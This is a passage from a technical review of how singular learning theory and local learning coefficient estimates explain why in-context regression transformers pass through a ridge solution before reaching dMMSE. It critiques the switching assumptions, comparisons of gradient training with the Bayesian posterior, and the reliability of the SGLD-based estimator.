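- **High M.** dMMSE has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher LLC. The switch requires so much data that the model should still be at ridge when training ends.

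They expect gradual change between these ranges. The theory does not give the values of M that separate the ranges, because these depend on LLCs that nobody can calculate for a transformer. The account becomes testable once researchers estimate the LLCs separately. Without those estimates, they could fit it to almost any pattern of results by calling whichever models detour "intermediate".

One test is whether the LLC of dMMSE rises with M and overtakes that of ridge. The crossing should come at or slightly below the M where detours begin, because a switch at very small n would leave no visible detour. In the 24 runs, detours began at around M = 6 to 16.

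In a second test, an individual model's LLC should rise and its loss should fall as the model moves from ridge to dMMSE. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) call this a Type-A transition in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. In their Type-B transitions, the loss stays the same and the LLC falls, which the formula can explain only through its lower-order terms. A drop in LLC caused by the move from ridge to dMMSE would count against the explanation.

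The prediction that the critical time increases with M is weaker evidence, because Raventós and colleagues had already observed this trend and other explanations could also account for it.

The theory predicts that, for every finite M, a network that can represent dMMSE well enough will eventually leave ridge. The ratio Δλ/Δℓ would have to exceed about 8.1 million for a model to stay at ridge through all 154 million sequences of the main training runs.

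### What the predictions assume

The switching condition assumes that lower-order terms cancel, so it ignores the multiplicities and the bounded terms. The multiplicities matter little unless they differ greatly, since log log n is only 2.3 at n = 19,800. The constants can matter more. Dropping the constant term would move the predicted pentagon-to-hexagon switch from 601 to about 445. For another pair of solutions, Chen and colleagues calculated that including the constant moves the switch from 327 to 380.

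In the illustrative example, a constant of 100 in favour of ridge would delay the switch from 19,800 to about 30,700, and the same constant in favour of dMMSE would bring it forward to about 8,000. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the constant includes half the difference between the two weight vectors' squared lengths. With 2.65 million weights, that difference could easily be in the hundreds. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these terms could influence the posterior, especially at low n.

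**Both solutions are local minima that the network can realize.** This assumption is harder to justify for ridge than for dMMSE. A predictor's excess training loss is its mean squared distance from dMMSE, so a blend of 99% ridge and 1% dMMSE has a lower loss than ridge, by about 2% of the loss gap between the two. Ridge is therefore not a local minimum among all possible predictors for any finite M. It can be one in the network's parameter space only if no small change to the weights moves the predictions towards dMMSE in this way. The barrier that Raventós and colleagues found along straight lines between trained models is consistent with separate regions but does not establish that ridge is a minimum.

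The relevant loss for dMMSE is that of the best approximation the network has the capacity to represent, which may be higher than the loss of the exact formula. If it is also higher than the loss of ridge, the theory predicts no switch from ridge to dMMSE.

The three-range argument also uses a single value for the LLC of ridge, even though the LLC depends on the training distribution, which changes with M.

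**The loss is a log likelihood.** The free energy formula uses the negative log likelihood, whereas the transformers minimize squared error. For Gaussian noise, the two are related by

$$-\log p(y \mid \text{context}) = \frac{(y - \hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

At a noise variance of 0.125, this multiplies the loss gap by 4 and leaves λ unchanged, because rescaling the loss alters the constant c in the volume formula but not the exponent. If the gap of 0.01 in the example were a squared error, the switch would move from 19,800 to about 4,170. Each sequence also contains 16 predictions, and the log likelihood sums over them while the training loss averages over them. If whole sequences are the independent examples, the gap is therefore multiplied by 64, and the switch comes at about 158 sequences. Predicting an actual training step requires settling these units first. The units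 do not affect the order in which models with different M switch, since the same factor applies to every model.

**Training steps stand in for sample size.** The simplest conversion multiplies the number of steps by the batch size. At 1,024 sequences per step, 19,800 sequences amount to about 19 steps. But the posterior at n reflects how well every possible setting of the weights fits all n sequences, whereas an optimizer has only one setting, which it adjusts a little at each step. The optimizer may therefore take a long time to reach a region that already has the lowest free energy. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses a more local version of the theory, which treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate Bayesian model.

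Carroll and colleagues suggest that some still unknown principle, which depends mainly on loss and LLC, shapes the path of training. They therefore use the log-odds formula only to predict qualitatively which solution comes first and how the pattern changes with M.

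## Does gradient training follow the Bayesian order?

The free energy formula describes how a Bayesian posterior moves between solutions as data increase, but it doesn't guarantee that an optimizer passes through the same solutions in the same order. Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training their six-feature autoencoder with gradient descent and also sampling its posterior.

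### From pentagon to hexagon in the posterior

Only one of the six features is nonzero at a time. Each feature has a vector in the plane (two weights) and a bias, a constant that the network adds to its output. The pentagon solution represents five features and ignores the sixth, while the hexagon represents all six. A third solution, written 5⁺, is a pentagon whose output for the sixth feature is always that feature's average value, 1/12.

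| Solution | LLC (λ) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (5-gon) | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with constant guess (5⁺) | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon (6-gon) | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The pentagon has the lowest LLC because the two weights and the bias of the ignored feature can vary widely without affecting the loss. The other two solutions constrain all three parameters. Each constrained direction adds 1/2 to the LLC, which accounts for the difference of 1.5.

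Without constant terms, the predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon occurs when n/log n = 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73, or n ≈ 445, as given earlier. The hexagon has larger weights, which a standard Gaussian prior makes less probable by a factor of e^2.75. Including this constant raises the prediction to n ≈ 601. The posterior samples switched between n = 600 and n = 700.

This agreement depends on a factor of one half in the loss. The paper defines the likelihood as exp(−½‖x − x̂‖²), where x̂ is the reconstruction, so the negative log likelihood is half the squared error. The published losses are the full squared error, as the simpler case of five features confirms. There, the square solution reconstructs four features perfectly and outputs zero for the fifth, which is active one time in five and has an average square of 1/3 when active. The full squared error is therefore 1/15, or 0.0667, which matches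 the published value. Halving the losses to match the stated likelihood changes the predictions considerably.

| Loss in the formula | No constants | With the prior's constant |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 445 | 601 |
| Halved to match the likelihood | 1,010 | 1,317 |

The appendix says the sampler used the likelihood with the one half, which would mean the switch came at about half the predicted n. The close match stands if the code left out the one half. Other bounded terms could also make up the difference, since Chen and colleagues include only the prior's contribution and note that these constants are poorly understood. To bring the prediction with the one half down to 650, the missing terms would have to favour the hexagon by a factor of about 330.

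The predicted order of the solutions is more reliable than the exact sample sizes at which the posterior switches between them. In the five-feature version, a square with a constant guess for the fifth feature has a lower loss than the plain square, but the formula predicts that it will never hold most of the posterior, because the pentagon overtakes the plain square first. The samples matched this prediction. Halving every loss would delay these switches without reordering them.

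The sampler also had trouble moving between solutions when n was large, because more data concentrate the posterior around each one. At n = 4,000, most of its chains began in 5⁺ and rarely left, and only one moved from there to the hexagon. Even a method designed to sample the posterior can therefore stay in a region that no longer holds most of the posterior probability.

### Loss falls and complexity rises under gradient descent

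Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to train the six-feature network on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes through the data, in batches of 20. They started each run close to a square solution to make it likely to pass through solutions with high loss. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

The loss curves had long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and the plateaus matched the losses of known solutions. The estimated LLC jumped at each drop. One sequence went from a square with a constant guess to the pentagon and then to 5⁺. The loss fell from 0.104 to 0.069 and then 0.062, while the LLC rose from about 5 to 7 and then 8.5.

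The free energy formula predicts this pattern for a growing dataset. But the dataset here stayed at 1,000 examples, so the posterior did not change while the network moved through these solutions. The experiment therefore compares the order of solutions over training steps with the order predicted over sample sizes.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Fewer than half of the 30 random seeds in the first experiment produced any transition. The LLC estimates for the simplest squares were sometimes negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the sampler's settings and argue that the ranking of the solutions is still correct.

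The runs also departed from the posterior. At n = 1,000 most posterior samples were hexagons, but Chen and colleagues never observed gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon. It moved to 5⁺ instead. The hexagon has the same LLC as 5⁺ and a lower loss, so a rule based only on loss and LLC would choose the hexagon. Gradient descent probably reaches 5⁺ instead because it is closer to the pentagon. To get there, the network only has to adjust the weights and bias of the unused feature, whereas the hexagon requires it to rearrange the other five vectors as well.

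This matters for transient ridge because Carroll and colleagues suggest that an unknown principle, depending mainly on loss and LLC, shapes the path of training. In the autoencoder, loss and LLC correctly predict that the network will move towards lower loss and higher complexity, but not which solution it will reach.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that when gradient training moves a network from solution A to solution B, most of the posterior mass also shifts from A to B at some sample size. They call this shift the Bayesian antecedent of the training transition, and the general claim the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

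The hypothesis applies in one direction only. A switch in the posterior need not appear in training, because the two regions may be far apart or separated by a high loss barrier. The switch from pentagon to hexagon is an example.

The hypothesis requires only that the posterior change its ranking of A and B, and a third solution can be more probable than both. With the published losses and constants, 5⁺ becomes more probable than the pentagon at n ≈ 1,590. The hexagon is far more probable than either by then, and the networks that made this transition had only 1,000 training examples. The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict when a transition will occur during training.

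The hypothesis that every transition in training has a Bayesian antecedent rules out some transitions. If solution B has a lower loss, local learning coefficient (LLC) and constant term than solution A, then A never has the higher posterior probability, so a move from A to B has no antecedent. Training nearly always lowers the loss, so the main test is whether the LLC rises. It rose in all eight kinds of transition that Chen and colleagues observed.

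When they added the prior's constants, six of the eight still appeared to have antecedents. The other two, both moves between squares that ignore several features, were unclear. Their predicted switches came at low n, where a small change in an LLC or a constant could remove the crossing, and the LLCs of these solutions were estimates.

All of this evidence comes from one small network. Chen and colleagues present the hypothesis as a conjecture and do not derive it from how gradient descent works.

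### When gradient noise resembles a posterior

For one kind of training, the connection to a posterior is exact. Suppose each step follows the gradient of the total loss, shrinks the weights slightly and adds Gaussian noise of the right size. With small enough steps and enough time, the weights θ follow the distribution

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma}{2T}\|\theta\|^2 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)\right),$$

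where γ is the strength of the shrinkage (weight decay), T sets the amount of noise and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. This is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior. It is also the basis of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which researchers use to sample parameters.

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is also noisy, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. But the size and direction of that noise depend on the current weights, and nobody calibrates it to make the weights follow a posterior distribution.

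Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training with SGD as diffusion through a porous material. The low-loss settings are the pores, and the LLC describes how much room they offer. Under their assumptions, the weights within a region settle into the distribution

$$p_s(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma L(w)}{D}\right), \qquad D = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}.$$

Here L is the average loss, γ is now a friction constant, D measures how fast the weights spread, and ξ is the length scale over which the theory averages. The spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly SGD reaches new parts of the region. Under a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL), so γ/D takes the place of n. Hennick and De Baerdemacker therefore describe SGD's distribution as a tempered posterior, which weights the data more or less heavily than Bayes' rule does.

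This result gives less support to the account of transient ridge than its name suggests. The Bayesian switch happens because n grows, but the ratio γ/D does not grow as training continues. The derivation also treats D, and so the LLC, as constant within the region. It therefore describes how SGD spreads out around one kind of solution and does not cover a move from ridge to dMMSE, which changes the LLC.

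The experiments are suggestive but not decisive. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network on a two-dimensional classification problem called two moons, then compared the solutions with an approximate posterior from SGLD. SGD put more weight on one cluster of solutions than the posterior did, but after tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly coincided. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker had chosen ξ by checking how well the theory fitted the SGD results, so part of the agreement comes from that choice.

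They also measured how far the weights of larger networks moved over time, and the distance followed a power law with R² of at least 0.98. But they calculated d_s by multiplying the fitted slope by 2λ, so the fit would be equally good for any value of λ. Whether their predicted bound, d_s ≤ λ, holds doesn't depend on λ either, because the bound reduces to the slope being at most 1/2. These results show that the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion, but they don't test whether the LLC is the reason.

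Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, derive a free energy from noisy training itself, rather than from a posterior. They describe the network by its error e, as a function of the input, and by an operator M̂ that determines how quickly training removes each component of that error. For a fixed M̂, the free energy is

$$F(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\langle e, \hat M^{-1} e\rangle - \sigma_\xi^2 \log \Omega(e).$$

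The first term penalizes error, especially the kinds that training removes slowly. In the second term, Ω measures how many parameter settings produce the same function, weighted by how often training visits them, and σ_ξ² is the noise scale. Networks therefore tend towards functions that many parameter settings can produce, as in SLT. Unlike in SLT, the strength of this tendency depends on the noise and has no log n term. At fixed Ω, the tendency disappears when training has no noise. The LLC also cannot replace Ω, because Ω depends on the optimizer.

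Zhang and colleagues propose comparing noisy and noiseless training at the same level of error. A similar experiment would be useful for transient ridge. Raventós and colleagues varied the batch size, but this changed the amount of data as well as the noise.

The derivation assumes noise of equal strength in every direction. Training on fresh data with noisy targets can meet this assumption if the target noise is much larger than the network's squared error. In-context regression uses fresh data and noisy targets, but with many tasks in eight dimensions, the targets' variance around the best prediction falls from about 8 at the first position to well below 1 at the last. Zhang and colleagues also note that their derivation does not cover varying learning rates or Adam, the optimizer commonly used for transformers. Adam scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients, and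 the network's current function does not determine those averages.

They do suggest how a switch could happen without n growing. Ω changes with the error during training, so the free energies of two competing solutions could cross. This might fit transient ridge better than a fixed balance between loss and noise, but they have not calculated a crossing for any network.

### Agreement after discarding stuck runs

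*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer test because it uses Adam. It is a study of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The researchers trained a one-layer network to output the previous token at each position of a 25-token sequence. They derived the posterior over attention patterns and reduced it to a competition between attending equally to every position and attending only to the previous one.

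The theory predicts an abrupt switch to copying at about 300 training sequences for softmax attention, the standard kind. Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences, and found the switch where the theory predicted it. Every softmax run reached the solution that the posterior favours.

Linear attention, a simplified version, learned to copy more gradually. Some of its Adam runs got stuck at a higher loss, and Lavie and colleagues left those out of the comparison. They selected runs by loss alone, without checking whether the attention patterns fitted the theory. They also sampled the posterior with SGLD, but started from the Adam-trained networks, so the two methods are not fully independent checks.

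The selection matters because a sampler that runs forever with even a little noise eventually escapes every poor minimum, while a run with no noise from the start can stay in one forever. The posterior corresponds to the noisy sampler, and ordinary training is closer to the noiseless run. Discarding the stuck runs removes the cases in which the posterior and training disagree.

Stuck runs are among the most important cases for transient ridge. A transformer that stays at ridge after the posterior has come to favour dMMSE is stuck, so a comparison that discards stuck runs cannot explain this behaviour.

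Even the softmax result concerns a different kind of transition, which appears only across separate networks trained on datasets of different fixed sizes. No network had to learn one solution and then replace it with another as more data arrived.

### What applies to transformers trained with Adam

The regression transformers are closer to the Bayesian setting than the autoencoder in one respect: they receive new sequences at every step, so n increases during training. However, the posterior at n multiplies the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE by n, while the optimizer computes each gradient from only the current batch. Having already processed a hundred million sequences does not itself strengthen the optimizer's pull towards dMMSE. Treating training steps as sample size is therefore an analogy, even after converting steps to sequences.

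The learning rate makes the analogy harder to defend. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, it was still rising when each transient model began to leave ridge. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, a higher learning rate adds noise and strengthens the bias toward functions that many parameter settings can produce. If ridge is such a function, the rising learning rate should have helped keep the models there. Their theory does not cover Adam, so this result doesn't refute it, but the result is evidence against explaining the departure as a gradual reduction in noise.

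These runs also did not use weight decay, which is the source of the Gaussian prior in the exact Langevin result and in the theory of Lavie and colleagues. The starting weights and the optimizer influence which solutions a transformer finds, but they do not give an explicit prior.

Another, more general obstacle to predicting the time of the switch is that the speed of gradient descent depends on how a network represents its function, while the LLC does not. In the earlier example with loss (ab − 1)², gradient descent removes a small error about twice as fast near a = 2, b = 1/2 as near a = b = 1, because the loss has about twice the curvature near the first point. A rule that uses only loss and LLC cannot capture this difference.

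The one prediction that carries over to gradient training is that the LLC should rise as a transformer moves from ridge to dMMSE. For training with Adam, this rests on the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis rather than on a theorem.

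## Measuring the complexity of fully trained transformers

Carroll and colleagues tested the predictions about the LLCs of ridge and dMMSE using an estimator from Lau and colleagues. It perturbs a model's trained weights and measures how much the loss rises.

### From free energy to a rise in loss

The free energy of a region contains the term λ log n. In principle, a researcher could calculate the free energy, subtract nLₙ(θ*) and divide by log n to get λ. In practice, the free energy is an integral over millions of weights. Lau and colleagues avoid the integral with a result of Watanabe's. Suppose the loss counts only β = 1/log n times as much in the posterior as it normally would. The average of nLₙ(θ) under this weakened posterior then has the same leading terms as the free energy. The estimator follows:

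$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(\theta)] - L_n(\theta^*)\right).$$

The average runs over weights drawn from

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right).$$

The last term is a tether. It pulls the weights back towards the trained setting θ* and replaces the hard boundary of a region.

The factor nβ follows from the volume law. If the volume of settings with excess loss below ε is cε^λ, the density of settings at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβε), so the excess loss has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ. The mean excess loss is 1/(2nβ) for the loss θ², which gives an estimate of 1/2, and 1/(4nβ) for θ⁴, which gives 1/4.

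Sampling replaces the remaining integral:

1. Start at the trained weights θ* and record the loss there.
2. Compute the gradient on a random batch and take the step
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta) + \gamma(\theta - \theta^*)\right] + \text{noise},$$
where the noise is Gaussian with variance η for each weight. This is SGLD.
3. Repeat until the loss stops rising, and discard these "burn-in" steps.
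4. Continue sampling, average the batch losses, subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ.

Lau and colleagues show that the estimator recovers the complexity term of the tethered problem, but they do not prove that this term equals the LLC. They conjecture that it does for suitable values of γ, based on their experiments.

### The settings for the regression transformers

Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for every model, to keep comparisons fair.

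| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | How strongly the loss resists the noise | 30 |
| Step size (η) | The size of each move and its noise | 0.00005 |
| Tether (γ) | The pull back to the trained weights | 0.01 |
| Batch size | Sequences used for each gradient and loss | 1,024 |
| Burn-in | Steps discarded at the start of each chain | 2,500 |
| Draws | Steps per chain that enter the average | 1,500 |
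| Chains | Independent repeats from the same weights | 8 |

Each estimate averages 12,000 batch losses. If the step size is too small, the chain does not settle in time and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, the sampler becomes unstable, which inflates the estimate or makes it diverge. Carroll and colleagues tried a grid of step sizes and nβ values on a few models and looked for a range in which the estimate hardly changed with the step size. Within that range they chose the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to the theoretical value of n/log n, and then the largest step size, to keep the chains short.

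The resulting nβ of 30 is still very low. n/log n equals 30 for a dataset of about 150 sequences, whereas these models trained on 154 million. A low nβ lets the sampler move into regions of high loss. On average, the sampled networks' loss exceeds the trained network's by the LLC estimate divided by 30, so any estimate above 3.75 means an increase of more than 0.125, the entire noise variance. The LLC is defined in the limit where the loss tolerance approaches zero, but at nβ = 30 the estimator measures the shape of the loss on a much coarser scale.

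The tether is also weak. On its own, it would let each weight spread around its trained value with a standard deviation of 10. For troublesome cases, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, which is at least a hundred times stronger. Sampling stays local mainly because the chains are only 4,000 steps long, and over that many steps noise alone moves a weight by about 0.45.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator's accuracy on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. These are the most realistic networks whose exact learning coefficients are known. Across 545 randomly generated networks with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters, the estimates closely followed the exact values. They were also accurate at weights found by training, as in practical use. But for networks of about a million parameters, the test used a million examples,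 which makes nβ = n/log n about 72,000, and chains of 50,000 steps. The test therefore supports the method but doesn't show that nβ = 30 and 4,000 steps give accurate values for a transformer.

### The crossing at the onset of transience

The LLC depends on the architecture as well as on the function, so the dMMSE and ridge formulas have no LLC of their own. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight *w* between 0 and 1 and outputs

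$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x).$$

In this model, the identity function has λ = 1/2 and a random lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the table is the "simpler" solution. Whether dMMSE is more complex than ridge likewise depends on the transformer.

Carroll and colleagues therefore use trained models in place of the formulas. The final weights of models that end training close to dMMSE represent dMMSE, and those of the model trained on unlimited tasks represent ridge.

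The losses matched the predictions. Carroll and colleagues found that the gap between the two formulas' losses shrank, and that each trained model had a loss similar to that of the formula it approximates.

The LLC estimates mostly followed the expected pattern. For models that end at dMMSE, the estimate rose with M and crossed the ridge value as transience set in. For large M, the estimates converged to the ridge value. Three smaller two-layer transformers showed qualitatively the same pattern. Two had an embedding size of 128, with one and four attention heads respectively, and the third had an embedding size of 256 and four heads. The pattern therefore does not depend on one choice of width, but because all four networks share a design, this is weaker evidence than a replication with a different kind of network.

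The crossing is the most informative result because the detours would have needed another explanation if the LLC of dMMSE had stayed below that of ridge.

However, the LLC estimates compared at the crossing come from different data. For M = 16, the tradeoff involves the LLC of ridge on sequences from those 16 tasks, but the ridge estimate comes from a model trained and measured on fresh tasks. Large-M models have nearly the same LLC as that model, which suggests that the LLC of ridge changes little once M is large. This doesn't establish whether the same value holds at M = 16, where no model ends training at ridge.

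### The plateau above M = 32

The LLC estimates for dMMSE grow with M but level off above M = 32. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest the trained models may approximate dMMSE incompletely. For instance, a model with M = 128 might store its tasks less precisely than a model with M = 32.

Coarse sampling could also produce a plateau. Storing more tasks may require extra precision that affects the loss only slightly, and the estimate would not reflect that precision if the sampler raises the loss by much more. Estimates at several larger values of nβ could help distinguish the two explanations, if the sampler remained stable.

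The plateau is hard to reconcile with the account's explanation of timing. Between M = 32 and M = 128, the critical time rises from 3,180 to 14,700 steps. If the difference in LLC stays constant over this range, the loss gap would have to shrink about fourfold to produce this delay under the switching condition, but it shrinks by less than half. With 128 tasks, dMMSE can usually identify the right one from four examples, while ridge still has a squared error of about 4 at that point, so dMMSE keeps most of its advantage. Either the true LLC of dMMSE keeps rising where the estimates do not, or something other than the Bayesian tradeoff causes much of the delay.

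Above the threshold, none of these models ends training at dMMSE, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they have no obvious way to estimate its LLC there. M = 128 is the largest value at which a trained model represents dMMSE. The prediction that would explain the threshold, that dMMSE has a much higher LLC than ridge at high M, therefore remains untested.

### Whether the chains had converged

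An estimate is reliable only if the sampled loss has stopped rising before the averaging begins. Carroll and colleagues plotted the loss along the chains and judged most chains stable. The exceptions were chains from the final checkpoints of low-M runs, which are also the checkpoints used for the dMMSE estimates.

Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can indicate significant underestimation of the LLC. If the loss in the low-M chains was still rising, the true LLCs are higher than the estimates, so the curve for dMMSE would rise less steeply with M than it appears to and cross the ridge value at a smaller M.

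Carroll and colleagues also used a numerical check, the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the average over the first 10% of the retained draws with the average over the last 50%, in units of the expected sampling error. Values between −2 and 2 usually indicate a chain that has settled, but most chains fell well outside this range. Carroll and colleagues disregarded these results, arguing that tightly clustered samples make the diagnostic too sensitive to tiny trends. They instead expressed the same difference as a percentage of the overall average. This percentage was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22.

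They are right that the drift is small in practice, since 1% would not change any ranking in which the models are far apart. But the percentage only measures drift within 1,500 draws, not where the loss would settle in a longer run. Suppose the loss has a second derivative of 0.1 along some direction. That direction should add 1/2 to the LLC, but at these settings the sampler would reach only about 45% of that contribution after all 4,000 steps. A large network could have many flatter directions, which would take longer still, and their slow growth might look negligible in any short window.

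### Later checks on the estimator

*From Global to Local* (2025) compared standard SGLD, which Carroll and colleagues used, with a version that adjusts each weight's step size according to the recent size of its gradients. The comparison used LLC estimates for individual attention heads at four step sizes. The adjusted version gave more consistent curves and fewer spikes in the loss. When the step size was too large, the adjusted version failed visibly, whereas standard SGLD could give plausible but inaccurate estimates. Carroll and colleagues searched for a range of stable step sizes, which offers some protection against such errors, but the search covered only some models and used shorter chains than the final estimates.

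#### Compressibility

If a solution tolerates large changes to its weights, it should also survive crude rounding. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used this idea to check LLC estimates in networks whose true LLC is unknown. Imagine rounding each of P weights to a grid with spacing h. The volume of one grid cell is about h^P, and the cell must fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume is about ε^λ. Solving for the spacing gives the number of bits needed per weight:

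$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{P}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

One study rounded the weights of Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found the coarsest grid that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of grid levels needed grew linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² of at least 0.98. This supports the LLC estimator because the estimator relies on SGLD and rounding does not.

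The high R² overstates this support. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, so plotting the grid levels against the training step gives similar curves. Other kinds of compression matched the LLC less closely. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its LLC kept rising. Adding equal-sized noise to every weight gave a more complicated relationship.

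The absolute values are a bigger problem. Urdshals and colleagues obtained LLCs in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, and they consider these values unrealistic. With a tolerance of 0.5, an LLC of 500 would imply a leading term of 500 bits for the entire network, far too few to store a language model. They also set nβ to 30 because sampling was unstable at the theoretically justified temperature, and they report that the estimates change with nβ. They therefore compare only checkpoints of one model under fixed settings and assume that the error affects all checkpoints alike. Carroll and colleagues need a somewhat stronger assumption because they compare models that share an architecture but differ in training data.

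#### Variance instead of a baseline

The estimator of Lau and colleagues subtracts the loss at the trained weights, so any error in this baseline is multiplied by nβ in the result. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, avoids the baseline by using the variance of the sampled losses. Under the gamma distribution above, this variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² also gives λ.

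Batch noise inflates this variance, because two batches give different losses even at identical weights. Cai evaluates several batches at each sampled set of weights, estimates the noise from how much their losses differ, and subtracts it. In a toy model with the loss θ² and nβ = 10,000, the estimate of λ was 6.83 without the correction and 0.58 with it. A sampler with that step size should give 0.55, and the true λ is 0.5.

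The correction also mattered in real networks. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected measure fell in all five networks while the corrected one rose.

This finding does not directly undermine the transformer estimates, because Carroll and colleagues average losses, and batch noise tends to cancel in an average, whereas it always adds to a variance. Cai's results are more relevant to the weak tether. In the MNIST networks, the size of the late change depended on how tightly the tether held the weights, and Cai treats the measurement as specific to that scale rather than as an estimate of the LLC. Applying both methods to the same regression transformers would be a useful check, since they should agree if the sampler has settled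 and the scale is fine enough.

#### Measuring volume directly

The LLC describes how fast the low-loss volume shrinks but leaves out the constant factor c. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume itself in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start at the trained weights, choose a random direction and search for the distance at which the network's outputs have changed by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence. Repeating the search in many directions gives an estimate of the volume, weighted by the distribution used to initialize the weights.

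One test of the method used image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, about the size of the main regression transformer. One classifier was trained with an extra term that made it perform badly on a held-out set while still fitting its training data. It ended with a smaller volume than the normal classifier. The volume around a Pythia model with 31 million parameters also tended to fall during training. Both results fit the idea that more specialized solutions occupy less volume.

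This approach is useful for comparing ridge with dMMSE because it estimates the whole volume on which the posterior at finite n depends, including the constants that the switching condition drops. It also does not require the weights to be at a local minimum, and it is doubtful that ridge's weights are. Its main drawback is inaccuracy, because a few directions can account for almost all the volume and random sampling usually misses them. The simplest version typically underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Favoring flatter directions when sampling improves the estimate, but Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close it comes to the true volume.

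One of their results is hard to reconcile with LLC estimates. For small changes in output, the volume shrank with an exponent of about P/2, the value for a regular model. If that held for every solution, their LLCs would not differ. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the Gaussian weighting cuts off the flat directions, or that measuring changes in output is stricter than measuring loss. The second explanation would not apply to a transformer that implements dMMSE exactly, because its excess loss equals the mean squared change in its predictions, making the two measures proportional. The discrepancy would then have to come from the weighting or from the tendency to miss long flat directions.

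### Rankings and absolute values

Some of the predictions depend only on the order of the LLCs, including that the LLC of dMMSE rises with M, and that it starts below the LLC of ridge and ends above it. Scaling every estimate by the same factor would not affect either prediction. Uneven errors are a bigger problem, and the unsettled low-M chains are a likely source of them. These errors could change the M at which the two LLCs cross, but if the estimates for M = 32 and above are accurate, only large errors could remove the crossing.

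Predicting how much later one model switches than another requires the ratio of the differences in LLC between dMMSE and ridge, not just a ranking. A common scaling factor cancels in this ratio, but a plateau caused by the estimator would distort it.

The number of sequences at which a switch should happen depends on the absolute difference in LLC, and so does whether a model above the threshold should have left ridge within 154 million sequences. The transformer LLC estimates are not accurate enough to calculate either, and there is no estimate for dMMSE above the threshold.

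## Measuring complexity during training

Researchers can test whether the LLC rises when a transformer moves from the ridge solution to dMMSE by estimating the LLC at many checkpoints of a single run. They also need a baseline, because the LLC changes during training even when a model has no second solution to move to.

### A baseline with unlimited tasks

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides this baseline. Its regression transformer has two layers and 51,717 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Carroll and colleagues' main model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps on problems with d = 4 and K = 8, drawing a new Gaussian task for every sequence, so the model had no fixed task set to memorize.

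They estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints and divided training into stages at the plateaus of the curve. To find the plateaus, they smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and looked for points where the slope was zero or nearly zero. The idea comes from internal model selection, where a plateau in the LLC suggests that the model is near one solution before it moves to another. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the definition of "nearly zero".

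| Training steps | LLC | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | Rises | The model learns to predict about zero for every context |
| 1,000–40,000 | Rises | It learns to use the examples in the context |
| 40,000–126,000 | Falls | It improves on typical sequences but gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | Falls | It remains fragile on large inputs, and more internal weights shrink towards zero |

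They found no significant change in behaviour or structure after step 320,000.

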